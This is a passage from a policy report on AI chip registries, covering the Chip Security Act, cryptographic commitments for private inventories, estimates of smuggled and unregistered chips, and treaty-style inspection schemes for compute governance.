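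Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, objected to the phrase before the House committee voted in March 2026. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he argued that even hinting at reports to the American government on customers' computing would worry friendly countries, and that Chinese companies would advertise their own chips as "tracking-free". The association's members sell the chips and cloud services in question, so they have money at stake, but he was right that the bill raised the possibility of requiring such reports.

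Huizenga's June 2026 amendment no longer mentions workload verification or changes to illegally acquired chips. But it still lets the Secretary study any other method for preventing unauthorised "use, access, or exploitation", which a future Secretary could read to include workload checks. Congress could prevent that reading by adding one sentence that excludes them. The wording may still change, because in November 2026 the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

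The amendment also lets the Secretary record each chip's "current end-user" but doesn't define that term. If it means the data-centre operator, the record would show little more than who has the chip. If it includes companies that rent the chips, the record would become a running log of customers' activity, which an ordinary registry does not contain.

Supporters of the bill reply that location checks are harmless compared with what the industry already collects. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out in its fact sheet *The Chip Security Act* that operators monitor each GPU's power use and temperature, and that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. This is a fair point about the industry, but it is also a reason for regulators to be careful with tools like Fleet Intelligence, which combine location with health monitoring. A registry should receive the chip's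 identity and the location result, while the power readings should stay with the customer.

### The argument over back doors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors, or hidden ways to bypass a device's normal security, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator claimed that the chip had built-in technology for tracking it and shutting it down remotely, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China, as CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would allow remote access or control.

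*China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, says the regulator acted under laws on network security, data security and personal information. It also mentions that some American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. Those calls are weak evidence that the H20 had tracking, because the chip was on the market well before the Chip Security Act existed.

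Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post from August 2025, rejects both the accusation and proposals to build in a kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely. It compares such proposals to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that access system. Only one commercial phone used the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act.

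The comparison with the Clipper Chip works much better against kill switches than against location checks. The Clipper Chip was meant to let the government read private messages, while the timed reply in a location check contains only a signature on a random number. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that the chip's owner would control the software that makes the check and know what it did. Nvidia accepts in its post that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

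Fleet Intelligence is harder to call optional now that Nvidia requires some foreign cloud providers to use it. A smuggler would remove an optional program, so a useful check needs a penalty for switching it off. But a condition that the buyer knows about and can inspect is very different from secret access. The buyer can turn the software off and accept that the registry will list its chips as unverified.

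The Fund goes too far when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. The text it quotes says that the bill may not be construed as requiring a kill switch, so an official could still be free to ask for one under other powers. The Fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem, but the June amendment allows the Commerce Department to keep its own record of every exported chip's location.

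Critics have a stronger argument about ordinary bugs. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the mechanism to locate chips in sensitive government and military systems, or to disable them. A leak would do less damage if the landmark servers stored only whether each chip had answered in time, and not every measurement. To reduce the risk of sabotage, the program that answers the landmark should do nothing else and have no authority to change the chip's settings.

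### What a serial number gives away

Even a list with no names or addresses can leak information if the serial numbers run in sequence. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. Someone could try to estimate AI chip production the same way, using serial numbers from loan filings, resale photographs or a leaked part of a registry.

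Suppose a manufacturer numbers its units 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an analyst sees units 900, 2,300, 3,100, 4,800 and 6,000. The 5,995 unobserved numbers below 6,000 fall into five gaps, which average 1,199 numbers each. The analyst can guess that a similar gap separates the highest observed number from the true total, which gives an estimate of 6,000 + 1,199 = 7,199 units.

If k is how many numbers the analyst has seen and m is the highest, the general formula is:

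estimated total = m + m/k − 1

Five serial numbers give only a rough estimate. If the true total were 10,900, there would be about a 5% chance that all five numbers were 6,000 or lower, so the analyst can't confidently rule out a total of 10,000. Fifty numbers with a maximum of 7,000 would give an estimate of 7,139, and the analyst could be about 95% confident that the total was below 7,430. If the numbers came with shipping dates, the analyst could also estimate monthly production.

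Starting the serial numbers at 500,001 would not hide the total, because an observer could infer the starting point from the lowest numbers. The estimate depends on the observed numbers being a random sample. An observer with five numbers from a single early delivery could learn little about how many units the manufacturer made later. A manufacturer can prevent the estimate from working by assigning numbers at random from a range much larger than its production.

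The registry's own entry numbers could also reveal how fast it is growing if they were assigned in order. A company that received entry 41,000 on 1 March and entry 47,000 on 1 April would know that the registry had added about 6,000 entries in between. Assigning the numbers at random would prevent this with almost no extra work.

### Committing to a list without showing it

Arms-control researchers have worked on a harder version of the same problem. The United States has wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites and weapons at the start of disarmament talks, but if the talks failed, North Korea would have handed over a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes that North Korea write the complete declaration at the start, publish a short code that commits it to the contents, and reveal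 the sites one at a time as the talks progress. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had explored the idea for warhead inventories.

The code is a cryptographic commitment, which lets its author reveal a hidden record later but not change it. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Anyone can calculate the code from the text, but nobody has a practical way to recover an unpredictable text from its code or to find two texts with the same code.

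A data-centre operator with 11,400 chips could use the method like this:

1. The operator writes a record for each chip, with its serial number, model and rack position.
2. It adds a long secret random value to each record and hashes the two together.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It then pairs up the results and repeats the process until only one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
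4. It publishes the root and gives each record a position number in the tree.
5. An inspector picks 60 positions at random.
6. For each position, the operator reveals the record, its random value and the 14 other hashes needed to recalculate the root.
7. The inspector recalculates the root, compares it with the published one, and goes to the rack to look for the chip.

In a tree of four chips, A to D, for example, the operator opens C's record by revealing it along with its random value, the hash for D, and the combined hash for A and B. The inspector hashes C's record with its random value, joins the result to D's hash, and hashes the pair. The inspector then joins that hash to the combined hash for A and B and hashes once more. If the result matches the published root, C's record was in the original list. The inspector sees only hashes for the other three chips.

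The random value is essential because serial numbers are easy to guess. A ten-digit serial number has only 10 billion possible values. Someone who had the plain hash of a serial number could hash all 10 billion and look for a match, which would take ten seconds on a computer that made a billion guesses a second. Adding the model and facility to the record would not help much, because if there were 1,000 plausible combinations, the search would still take less than three hours. A random value of 256 bits has about 10^77 possibilities, too many for any computer to search.

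Each record also needs its own random value, since otherwise opening one record would expose them all. The values should change whenever the operator publishes a new list. If they stayed the same, an unchanged hash would reveal that the chip had not moved.

The operator may also want to hide its total number of chips. It could add blank records to fill all 16,384 places in a 14-level tree, but about 30% of the places would then be blank, so the inspector would have to open about 86 to find 60 real chips. The share of blanks among them would also let the inspector estimate the total to within about 1,600 chips. Declaring the total would reveal somewhat more but save both sides some work.

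If a public random number determines the sample, neither side has to trust the other to choose it fairly. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests using public random number generators to select missile silos that a country would show to be empty. A chip inspector could use a public random number drawn after the operator published its root. The operator could then be sure that the inspector wasn't picking records to spy on a particular customer, and a regulator could be sure that an auditor friendly to the operator hadn't let it choose the records.

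Philippe and his co-authors add two features that a chip registry could borrow. The first is layered records, which let a country initially reveal that a site exists and what type it is, and reveal the number of warheads there only before an inspection. A chip operator could similarly show a regulator the model and country of its chips and reveal their rack positions only to inspectors. The second is a random number in each record, supplied by the other side, which proves that the operator created the commitment after receiving that number and did not reuse an old list.

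### What a commitment cannot catch

Publishing a root prevents an operator from rewriting its list when it hears that inspectors are coming, but not from leaving chips out from the start. If it owned 11,400 chips and committed to 11,384, every record the inspector opened would match the root, even if the sixteen missing chips were in Shenzhen. The inspector would still have to check servers picked from the floor and compare the operator's total with manufacturers' shipping records.

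Philippe and colleagues propose a partial solution to missing entries. They lay a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea and give each point a fixed position in the tree, although they expect only 100 to 200 sites. Every position without a declared site contains a commitment to "nothing here". If American intelligence suspected a particular valley, North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there without revealing anything about other locations. If it had not declared one, inspectors would visit the valley. North Korea would therefore take a considerable risk by leaving a site out.

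A registry could give each possible serial number a fixed place in the same way. Ten-digit numbers would leave billions of places in the tree empty, but cryptographers have designed structures that do not require the operator to store them all. If a chip's serial number turned up on a server in an operator's hall, the operator would have to open the record for that chip or prove that it had never declared it.

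Commitments also stop the usual search from finding a chip listed by two holders. Two operators who commit to the same serial number will use different random values, so their hashes will look unrelated.

A regulator could calculate a second code for each chip from its serial number and a secret key. The same serial number always gives the same code, so a chip registered to two holders would produce a match. Someone who stole the codes couldn't test guessed serial numbers without the key. The regulator could, because it has the key and there are only 10 billion serial numbers to try. To prevent this, two agencies could each hold part of the key, so that neither can calculate a code without the other. A dishonest operator could still make up a serial number, but the manufacturer would have no record of it.

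The second code would also help investigators trace a chip to its last holder. If a serial number turned up in a Shanghai bank filing and the registry contained only commitments, investigators would have to ask every operator in turn. With the second code, the two agencies could together calculate the code for that number and see which operator had submitted it. Neither agency could carry out such a search alone.

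More elaborate systems can also check each change to the records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system that links each new commitment for a warhead to the previous one, creating a hidden history of its movements. Every update includes a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. A country could use one to prove that it had moved a warhead only to a permitted site, without naming the site. The design combines an American and a Russian hash function, so each country needs to trust only its own. The researchers' team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

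Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that the system depends on accurate data. They argue that the United States and Russia already keep careful records of their warheads, because losing track of one would be dangerous and keeping a second, false set of books would be difficult. A large cloud company also has good reasons to track its GPUs, but a shell company that plans to disappear in six months does not, and a cryptographic proof about its records would be worthless if the records were false.

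Commitments are probably more trouble than they are worth for export enforcement. BIS already has the authority to collect much of the information from exporters, and it needs to search the records quickly when a chip goes missing. Commitments make more sense between rival governments, neither of which would give the other a full list.

### Simpler protections

Thresholds can keep many people out of the registry. The June amendment's limit to data-centre products, for example, would leave out ordinary gaming cards. Exempting small owners of data-centre chips as well would help smugglers who buy in small lots. A better compromise would have the registry list the chip and its seller, while the seller keeps the buyer's name and address. An official who needed the name would have to ask for it and give a reason.

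Most users of the registry don't need exact locations. An analyst looking for chips diverted from Malaysia to China needs only the country where each chip is located, and an inspection team can get the street address when BIS assigns it a visit. The operator could keep the rack list and publish a cryptographic commitment to it, so that the operator couldn't change the list unnoticed before the inspectors arrived. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says remote checks locate a chip only to within about 50 miles, so they would reveal little beyond the region.

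The registry should log every search, with the official's name and the reason, and someone outside the team should review the log. But a log helps only after someone has misused the data, so the registry should also limit how many records one person can see. If an official normally looks up 20 chips a week, a request for 40,000 should require a second person's approval.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS would run the landmark servers. Central responsibility would make missing chips easier to notice, but it would put the most valuable data in one place. The organisation could reduce the damage from a break-in by storing owners' names separately from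 facility addresses, with different staff in charge of each.

The law also needs to limit what the government may do with the data. The June amendment would apply the confidentiality section of existing export law, which generally keeps licensing information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. This would stop a competitor from getting the registry by requesting it, but it would not stop officials from using it for other purposes. A Malaysian operator might reasonably fear that American trade negotiators would study its expansion plans, or that officials would pass them to an American rival. Congress could allow the data to be used only for investigating diversion, make other uses a crime, and require BIS to delete a chip's record a few years after the chip is confirmed destroyed. Operators would then have less reason to hide an embarrassing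 repair or a late delivery.

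## Hardware that never enters the registry

A registry is accurate if every entry is true, and complete if it lists every chip it should. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips in Johor and keeps another 2,000 in an undeclared building across town. Inspectors could check all 10,000 and find each one where the registry lists it. The registry would be accurate but incomplete, because it would omit a sixth of the operator's chips.

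Sampling more of the declared chips would not reveal the gap, because the 2,000 chips are not on the list that inspectors sample from. Inspectors can also pick servers from the floor and look them up in the registry, but this tests the registry's completeness only for the rooms they enter.

### Chips sold before registration began

Companies have already bought millions of accelerators that nobody had to register. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates these sales from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports. It measures them in H100-equivalents (H100e), which compare each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written soon after the Super Micro charges of March 2026, cites an Epoch total of 20 million H100e worldwide. According to Epoch's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most of its estimates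 is about twice the low end. The figures leave out smaller manufacturers and still count chips that have gone out of service.

Chips sold before the registry opened would soon make up a small share of total computing power. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grew at that rate, the older chips' share would fall to 40% after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. But many of those chips would still work, so the registry would be missing nearly as much computing power as on its first day.

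Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the total was 20 million H100 equivalents, everyone else held nearly 6 million.

Some of these companies also design chips for their own use, which a registry built around sales could miss. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, or roughly 1.3 to 2 million H100e. Nobody resells these chips, and a plan to register new chips only through Nvidia and AMD, which looked nearly complete in 2024, would leave them out. Google's chips are a larger gap. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make them, shipped about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Requiring whoever orders chips from the fab to report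 them would close this gap fairly easily.

### Smuggled chips

If a smuggler moves a chip after the manufacturer has registered it, an inspector can discover this by looking for the chip at its listed address. Chips smuggled before registration began have no entry, so inspectors have no address to check. Nobody knows how many of these chips there are, but three groups have published estimates.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to the end of 2025 |
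|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e, based on CNAS | 312,000 H100e (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 H100e (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 H100e (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 H100e (290,000–1.6 million) |

CNAS (2025) produced the first of these with a probability model built on known smuggling cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods. The first adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100e, then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China and schemes that nobody noticed. The second multiplies the number of grey-market vendors in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid the vendors. The two methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100e,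 and the published figure blends them. Counted as chips rather than H100e, the blended median is about 466,000, close to the estimate of more than 450,000 that Tavenner cites.

The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that between 10% and 80% is detected, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the allegations were true, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 350,000 H100e, and 10% would imply 2.8 million.

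The Super Micro case (about 141,000 H100e) and the Megaspeed case (about 111,000) make up nearly 90% of the 282,000. The Megaspeed figure comes from reports that the company imported at least 136,000 GPUs by late 2025, while Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, in unopened boxes or somewhere Nvidia did not look. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have been diverted.

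The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrows much of its vendor model from CNAS. The estimates can also change quickly. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to news of the Super Micro charges.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit.

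The totals from documented individual shipments are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought over about six months. C4ADS says these counts almost certainly understate the total, since they include only chips named in the documents it could find.

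### Chips from fabs outside the scheme

A registry run by the United States and its allies would also miss chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. The largest producer is Huawei, which makes the Ascend line of AI chips. You et al. estimate that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, equal to 530,000 H100e (range 450,000 to 620,000). The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 chips. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had also been using silicon from TSMC.

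ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chip companies made 904,000 H100e in total, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei made about 700,000 of these, and at least nine other companies made the rest. Adding ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports and smuggling gives about 1.8 million H100e inside China, so a registry of American designs would miss about half of the total even if it listed every American chip.

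Chinese production is small compared with the world's. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites an Institute for Progress forecast that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Leaving these chips out of a registry matters little for export controls but would matter a great deal for an agreement to limit computing power.

### Registering old chips

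*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes finding existing AI chips through self-reports backed by physical inspections. The five largest owners could probably report most of their chips from existing inventories. Smaller owners may have bought second-hand chips with no paperwork, and some will suspect that their chips were smuggled.

An amnesty would let owners register by a deadline without being punished for old gaps in their records. Its terms would be hard to set, because covering smuggled chips would legalize them and reward their buyers, while excluding them would lead their holders to keep quiet. A reasonable compromise would waive the penalty for holders who produce the chips and name the seller, but still penalize the seller. A data centre in Shanghai would still have little reason to come forward, so the amnesty would mostly bring in chips in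 countries where BIS or a local regulator has some influence.

After the deadline, the regulator could compare the serial numbers of the chips manufacturers had shipped with those in the registry, then list the unregistered chips and the first buyer of each. Some would be unregistered because they had failed. At CNAS's rough failure rate of 5% a year, about 14% of chips would fail within three years, and many owners would have thrown them away without recording the serial numbers. A smuggler could falsely claim to have done the same, so a buyer who claimed to have scrapped far more than 14% should have to show receipts.

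The regulator should start registering new chips as soon as it announces the scheme, even if it gives owners a year to report chips they already have. Huawei stockpiled chip components before American controls took effect, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. A long delay before registration begins would give buyers a similar opportunity to stockpile unregistered accelerators.

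### Reconciling a fab's output

For new chips, inspectors can compare a chip factory's output with what its customers register. They start by counting dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. If a factory processes 1,000 wafers with 60 large dies on each, and 70% of the dies pass their tests, it has 42,000 good dies. If each accelerator needs two, the registry should gain 21,000 entries, minus any accelerators that fail during packaging.

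A dishonest manufacturer could understate the share of dies that pass testing. If it reported 68%, it would have 1,200 dies left over, enough for 600 accelerators. Inspectors could check the reported share against the testing machines' logs and a count of the rejected dies, which the fab would have to keep. They could also count stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that few companies make, because each accelerator needs a fixed number. At eight stacks each, the 600 hidden accelerators would need 4,800 stacks that the manufacturer could not account for.

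Reconciliation is best at finding large-scale production, such as an undeclared batch of wafers. It does not show whether a die that was counted went to a lawful customer. TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese companies' AI work, sometimes in violation of American rules, according to the Institute for Progress. Inspectors would therefore need to know who ordered each batch and what product it was for. They should also visit the packaging companies' storerooms, since a company can keep dies for years before turning them into accelerators.

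None of this works at a fab that does not admit inspectors. Outsiders can only estimate its output, and for Huawei in 2025 those estimates differ by a factor of four.

### Finding the buildings

A separate registry of data centres would give inspectors a list of places to look for unregistered chips. A regulator can check whether the list is complete without entering any buildings, by comparing it with electricity companies' lists of large customers.

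Power use can help reveal unregistered chips because every running chip needs electricity. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre, with its cooling and other equipment, uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone.

| Number of H100s | Approximate power | What could reveal them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Purchase records, an informant or a visit |
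| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Electricity companies' records, or a data-centre registry with a 1-megawatt threshold |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | The same records, and perhaps cooling equipment visible from above |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Grid monitoring and satellite images |

Nearly all of the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so a large site needs fans, cooling towers or a water supply. An operator that generated its own electricity would avoid the grid's records but would still need fuel and cooling. But factories also use a lot of power and give off heat, so a site of 10,000 chips next to a steelworks might not stand out.

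You et al. used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that two American campuses held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, but only one of the campuses was confirmed to use Trainium2 exclusively.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring both chips and data centres but predicts that tracking chips will be more reliable. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and a developer can now train one model across several sites.

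### When one unregistered chip is enough

Inspectors may not have to find all the hidden chips, because a single unregistered chip would be enough to show a violation. Fetter and Garwin made this argument for tagging missiles during the Cold War, and it also works for a registry, with a registry entry in place of the physical tag.

Suppose a country is allowed 100,000 AI chips but secretly has 105,000, and inspectors find 500 chips in a building. If the agreement limits only the total, this doesn't prove a violation, because the 500 could be among the permitted 100,000. To prove one, the inspectors would have to count every chip in the country at about the same time, so that nobody could move chips between sites during the count. But if every permitted chip must be registered, the inspectors can look up the 500 serial numbers, and a single working chip without an entry proves a violation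 even if they don't know the total.

As with missile tags, this works only once all legal items are covered, which is a strong reason to deal with the old stock early. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers alone legally acquired about 198,000 A100s before the 2022 controls and about 1.5 million H20s later. The regulator would also have to allow for late paperwork, perhaps by giving the holder two weeks to show that the manufacturer or seller forgot to file a report.

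Finding unregistered chips also requires challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. If inspectors may enter only declared facilities, an operator can keep its unregistered chips elsewhere, and no number of visits will find them. If inspectors may visit any 10 of 200 suitable buildings each year, and one contains hidden chips, they have a 5% chance of choosing it in a single year and about a 23% chance over five years of random visits. If electricity records narrowed the list to 20 buildings, the chance would be 50% in the first year.

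Besides inspectors, a customs officer, a repair technician or a bank checking its collateral could come across an unregistered chip. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends paying whistleblowers, since a hidden operation with many sites needs many people to install and maintain the machines. It reports that the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer financial rewards and anonymous channels for reporting export violations.

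### Mixing registered and unregistered chips

Every exemption weakens the tagging argument. If owners of small clusters need not register, an inspector who finds a dozen unregistered chips has to prove that they belong to a cluster large enough to require registration.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses published experiments to simulate what a developer could do with such clusters, assuming that each site stays below 16 H100e, the registration limit in one proposed international agreement. It finds that a developer could use ordinary internet connections to train models large enough to require reporting under existing and proposed rules, without reporting them. At one of the modeled scales, this would cost about three times as much as using a single cluster, and efficiency falls steeply at the largest scale. The exact costs are uncertain because the simulated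 models are 10 to 300 times the size of those in the experiments behind the main efficiency estimates.

The paper also points out that newer training methods can combine different kinds of chips. A developer could register its new chips and add older, unregistered ones. If a rule limited a training run to 100,000 H100e, a developer using 90,000 registered H100e and 20,000 unregistered would appear to be within the limit while exceeding it by 10%.

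A regulator could allow for unregistered chips by lowering the limit on registered ones. If it believed that a developer could have at most 20,000 H100e unregistered, it would permit 80,000 registered. But this requires a good estimate of the unregistered stock. For China, the estimated range for smuggled chips alone is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, so a limit that allowed for the worst case might be too strict for China to accept.

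The threshold should also account for memory, because a chip that is slow by H100 standards can still hold a large part of a model. The H20, for example, counts as only about 0.15 H100e, although ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* would therefore require registration of any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. It estimates that the memory limit would force a developer to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of one large training run by roughly half. The developer could still train the model, but each extra site would need deliveries, electricity and staff, and would give people another chance to notice the chips.

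A regulator should also add up the chips across all the sites one company controls, as BIS does for connected data centres under its November rule. Otherwise a company could own a hundred clusters of 15 H100e each and register none of them.

A fixed threshold will also cover more small owners as chips improve. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so a single server with eight of them has about 20 H100e and would already have to be registered. Regulators will probably face pressure to raise the threshold to spare universities and start-ups, but raising it would let a developer hide more computing power at each site. It would be safer to keep the threshold low and make registration quick for owners of one or two servers.

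## How a registry would serve international inspections

Governments already let foreign inspectors into nuclear plants, missile bases and chemical factories under treaties that are the obvious models for an agreement on AI chips. Under these treaties, a state declares what it has, and inspectors check the declaration. The treaties differ mainly in how precisely they identify each item and how quickly inspectors can get in.

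### What earlier treaties allow

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and keeps accounts that inspectors can check. The state reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen, about the same delay that Grunewald and Fist's draft allows for chip transfers. For two decades, inspectors spent nearly all their time at declared locations. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones they had been inspecting.

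The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which states declare more of their nuclear industry and inspectors can visit more places. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, but they can give as little as two hours' notice to see another building at a site they are already visiting. A chip agreement would need the same right, because an operator could easily put undeclared servers in the hall next to the declared ones.

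Missile treaties are a closer model for a chip registry. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and gave each one a unique identifier. Each side notified the other when a missile moved or left service, usually within five days. Together they had sent more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The inspectors named the base only after they arrived in the country, then compared the identifiers there with the latest declaration.

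Under the original START treaty of 1991, American inspectors also permanently monitored the gate of a Russian missile factory at Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. A fab could have a similar checkpoint, but its guards would have to search much smaller packages, since a briefcase can hold hundreds of dies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors the widest access. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and can take up to another 108 hours to let it into the site. The host would have time to empty a small data centre in those five days, so a chip agreement would need faster access or at least inspectors at the exits from the first day. Under the convention's "managed access" rules,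 the host can also cover equipment, log off computers and offer inspectors a random selection of rooms instead of all of them.

Inspection rights depend on governments being willing to use and respect them. No state requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in its first 25 years. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

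### Shavit's design

Shavit applied this approach to AI chips in 2023, proposing a system to let governments check whether anyone had broken agreed rules on training large models. Tracking would begin at the fabs, where cameras on the key machines would help inspectors count the advanced chips. Other countries would monitor sales of lithography equipment for signs of a new fab. Wafers and dies would then travel under a chain of custody, with the latest holder responsible for any that went missing. When a chip reached its final owner, its identifier would go into a directory of chip owners.

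A consortium of governments would run the supply-chain monitoring, including the directory, for everyone who relied on it. A directory kept by one government would be of little use to its rivals, because they could not tell what that government had left out.

Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random. They could visit the data centre, or the owner could remove any storage that might contain secrets and send the chip to a neutral site. They would check the serial number to see whether the owner still had the right chip, look for tampering, and read a log of the chip's activity. Shavit assumes that a government with unlimited access to its own chips could defeat their security features, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that an inspector could see afterwards.

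The number of inspections needed depends on the size of the training run that governments want to detect. The table assumes that there are 10 million H100s worldwide and that inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden run within 30 days of its end.

| Training run | Operations | Chip inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| The size of GPT-3, from 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 2.4 million |
| The size of PaLM, from 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 300,000 |
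| Hypothetical | 10^25 | 77,000 |
| Hypothetical | 1.3 × 10^26 | 6,000 |

Random inspections are more likely to detect large training runs because these use more chips. Allowing for chips three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to check 232,000 chips a year to detect a run of 10^25 operations. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

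This comparison is now too optimistic, because the number of inspections rises with the world's total computing power. Shavit assumed a total equivalent to 30 million H100s. If the total grew 2.5-fold in 2026, from an estimated 20 million at the end of 2025 to 50 million, the same rule would now require about 380 inspectors, and a limit of 10^24 operations would require about 3,800.

### Two later proposals

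*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The paper also combines a registry with inspections, but because a state could move chips between visits, it would add cameras inside data centres and joint monitoring of everything that goes in or out, as START did at the missile factory. It estimates that inspections could begin within a year and joint monitoring within two. It recommends moving chips into fewer buildings, which would make them easier to watch without changing who owns or uses them.

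MIRI researchers later drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its executive council. The researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

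| | Shavit's design | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record | A consortium of governments | A central regulator | A technical body under the coalition |
| Which holdings count | Data-centre chips, with a possible exemption for individual buyers | AI chips, perhaps including those in fairly small data centres | Clusters above 16 H100 equivalents must be in monitored facilities |
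| Inspectors' rights | Random checks at the data centre or a neutral site | Visits, cameras and monitored gates | Continuing physical access, plus challenge inspections to find hidden chips |
| Response to a violation | An investigation if many chips are lost | Not covered | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project if necessary |

The limit of 16 H100s fits the draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, even though it looks very low. At the peak speed Shavit assumes, 16 H100s would need about two years of continuous running to perform that many operations. A thousand could do it in 12 days, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of peak speed. But even at 40%, the permitted 16 could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 in less than three weeks. The chip limit alone would therefore not stop people from skipping the approval that the draft requires for medium-sized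 runs.

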